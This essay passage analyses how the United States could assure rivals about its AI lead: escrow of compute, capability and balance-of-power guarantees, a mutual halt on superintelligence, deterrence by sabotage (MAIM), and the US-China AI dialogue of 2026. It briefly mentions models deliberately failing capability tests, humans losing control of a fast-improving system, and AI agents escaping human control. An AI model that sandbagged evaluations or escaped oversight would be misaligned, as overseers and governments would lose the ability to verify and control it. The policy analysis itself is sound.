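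Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand assets to a third party and forfeit them if it trampled a rival. Their value would then be part of m, so it would have to be at least V_D. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely. They also mention prized historical artefacts, because powerful AI wouldn't make these more abundant. An aggressive leader might try to take its assets back by force, but it would have to reach them before the holder destroyed them. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like shields or escrow today.

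### Limiting the lead

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of assurance. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state pull ahead as long as it doesn't threaten the security of others. A balance-of-power guarantee stops it from pulling far ahead. A capability guarantee is closer to a sovereignty guarantee, because it leaves the leader free to grow richer and more advanced in every other way.

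States could preserve a balance by capping the computing power used to train a model or each country's total computing power, sharing access to the best models, or giving each bloc the means to switch off the other's chips. Caps on training are relatively easy to verify, but better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and a state with more chips can use AI to find those algorithms sooner. A cap on measured capability would deal with this, but it would need tests that a developer couldn't make its model fail on purpose.

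Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to strongly prefer sovereignty guarantees, but they explain why a lagging state might refuse one. China, for example, could accept a ban on weapons foreseeable today, but by the time someone invented an unforeseen one, it might be far behind in technology and wealth and have much less bargaining power. It may therefore prefer to use its leverage early and demand a balance of power instead.

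In the signalling game, the rival's payoff is zero whenever the leader refrains from trampling it, so the game leaves out any harm from falling behind. If falling behind alone lowered the rival's payoff by 25 and war lowered it by 20, the rival would be worse off with a perfect capability guarantee than at war.

Not building superintelligence at all would limit the lead more drastically. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race for it believe, then racing is extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project. Humans would be more likely to lose control of a system that had improved very quickly, and the loss would be catastrophic. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

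They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, holding back together is worth 10 to each state and racing together is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If x is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is at least as good as racing when

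10x ≥ 2x + (1 − x)

or x ≥ 1/9. A state that is only 11% confident in the other should therefore hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If a government thought winning alone was worth 9, it would need 50% confidence. If it thought winning alone was worth more than 10, it would race even if it was sure its rival wouldn't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are sceptical of a voluntary halt for this kind of reason. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. The first argument also applies to a capability guarantee, because hacking and weapons design are among the last capabilities a defence ministry would give up.

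Katzke and Futerman's proposal may nevertheless be easier to check than a capability guarantee. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI spreads through the whole economy. A superintelligence project, in their view, would stand out because of its huge data centres, and no economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. If so, inspectors could more easily confirm that nobody was building superintelligence than that a popular programming assistant couldn't break into a military network. But that contrast looks weaker than it did in December 2024, because the companies that aim to build superhuman AI sell each improved model to ordinary customers, which makes it hard to say where commercial development ends and a superintelligence project begins.

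### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals protect themselves. They argue that states already live under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage the project. A rival would start with espionage and covert interference, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres.

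The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. For MAIM to work similarly, the leading state must be unable to protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that above-ground data centres can't withstand modern missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

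Under this approach, the rival doesn't have to believe any promise, but each side must know what the other will treat as a provocation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this clear in advance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that a rival doesn't mistake an ordinary commercial service for a bid for dominance.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, breaks the argument for deterrence by sabotage into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three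 claims hold. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that deterrence could fail at several points.

One weakness is that no single event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could expand its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Delaney suggests that uncertainty can also deter, and that China could show where its limits lie by starting with minor attacks. That might work, but it would mean finding the limits through a series of attacks between nuclear powers.

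Relying on sabotage also requires the leader to remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might not want AI companies to adopt the strongest level of security, since weaker security makes cyberattacks more effective and missile strikes less necessary. But weaker security would presumably also make the models easier for others to steal.

A guarantee is meant to make a rival less willing to attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the rival being willing to attack. The two could still support each other, because a leading state that feared sabotage would have a stronger reason to offer a guarantee, and the same inspections could serve both. Delaney doubts guarantees because he finds it hard to imagine the United States doing anything beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, since normal international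 pressure would no longer apply.

That objection is strong against promises and penalties but weaker against a real absence of capabilities, because the United States would have to break the guarantee before it had the advantage, when others could still respond. But if it gained its advantage in a way the guarantee didn't cover, Delaney's objection would apply in full.

### Is this an undue concession?

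Patell and Guest argue that restraint benefits the United States by making war less likely, in reply to the objection that it concedes too much to adversaries. In the game, a restrained leader gives up nothing it wants and avoids a loss of c.

The reply is less complete for a capability guarantee, which may also take away things the United States wants, such as better programming tools or new materials. The guarantee makes sense only if these are worth less than the expected harm from war that it prevents. If there would otherwise be a 10% chance that a rival would attack, and war would do the United States 20 units of harm, even a perfect guarantee is worth only 2 units. Leaving a narrow part of biology out of the training data might sacrifice less than that, but holding back every model's ability to program would almost certainly sacrifice more.

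Patell and Guest also acknowledge that if the United States learned to make binding commitments about its AI, adversaries might try to coerce it into making more of them. Respect for sovereignty is a reasonable demand, but others may not be. They leave for further research how the United States could limit its commitments to reasonable demands.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the subjects they have announced are far from guarantees of this kind. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep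 advanced models away from non-state actors.

The dialogue became more concrete at the leaders' summit in Washington in September. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't settle which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

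Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China welcomed the talks and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

In November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun with the setting up of the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. His remarks didn't make clear whether the delegations had already held the November meeting.

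Cooperating on these subjects would not limit what either government's own AI systems can do. The United States and China both have reasons to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and they can cooperate on that while developing the same capabilities for themselves. A capability guarantee would require the American government to go without those capabilities. InfoCom notes that Trump has described beating China as the priority in the AI race, which gives Beijing little reason to expect such an offer.

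The talks could still help prepare for one. Private assurances are what Patell and Guest call "cheap talk", because a leader can easily make them without meaning them. But they argue that regular contact gives each side some evidence about the other's aims and creates channels that governments could use to negotiate and monitor stronger commitments. Exchanging methods for testing models would be especially useful, since the two countries could not agree that a capability was absent without first agreeing on how to look for it.

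Companies have taken some steps that resemble a guarantee, but for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, tried to weaken Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skills before selling it. A rival government would want the same effort applied to the most capable models the American military could obtain, including unreleased ones.
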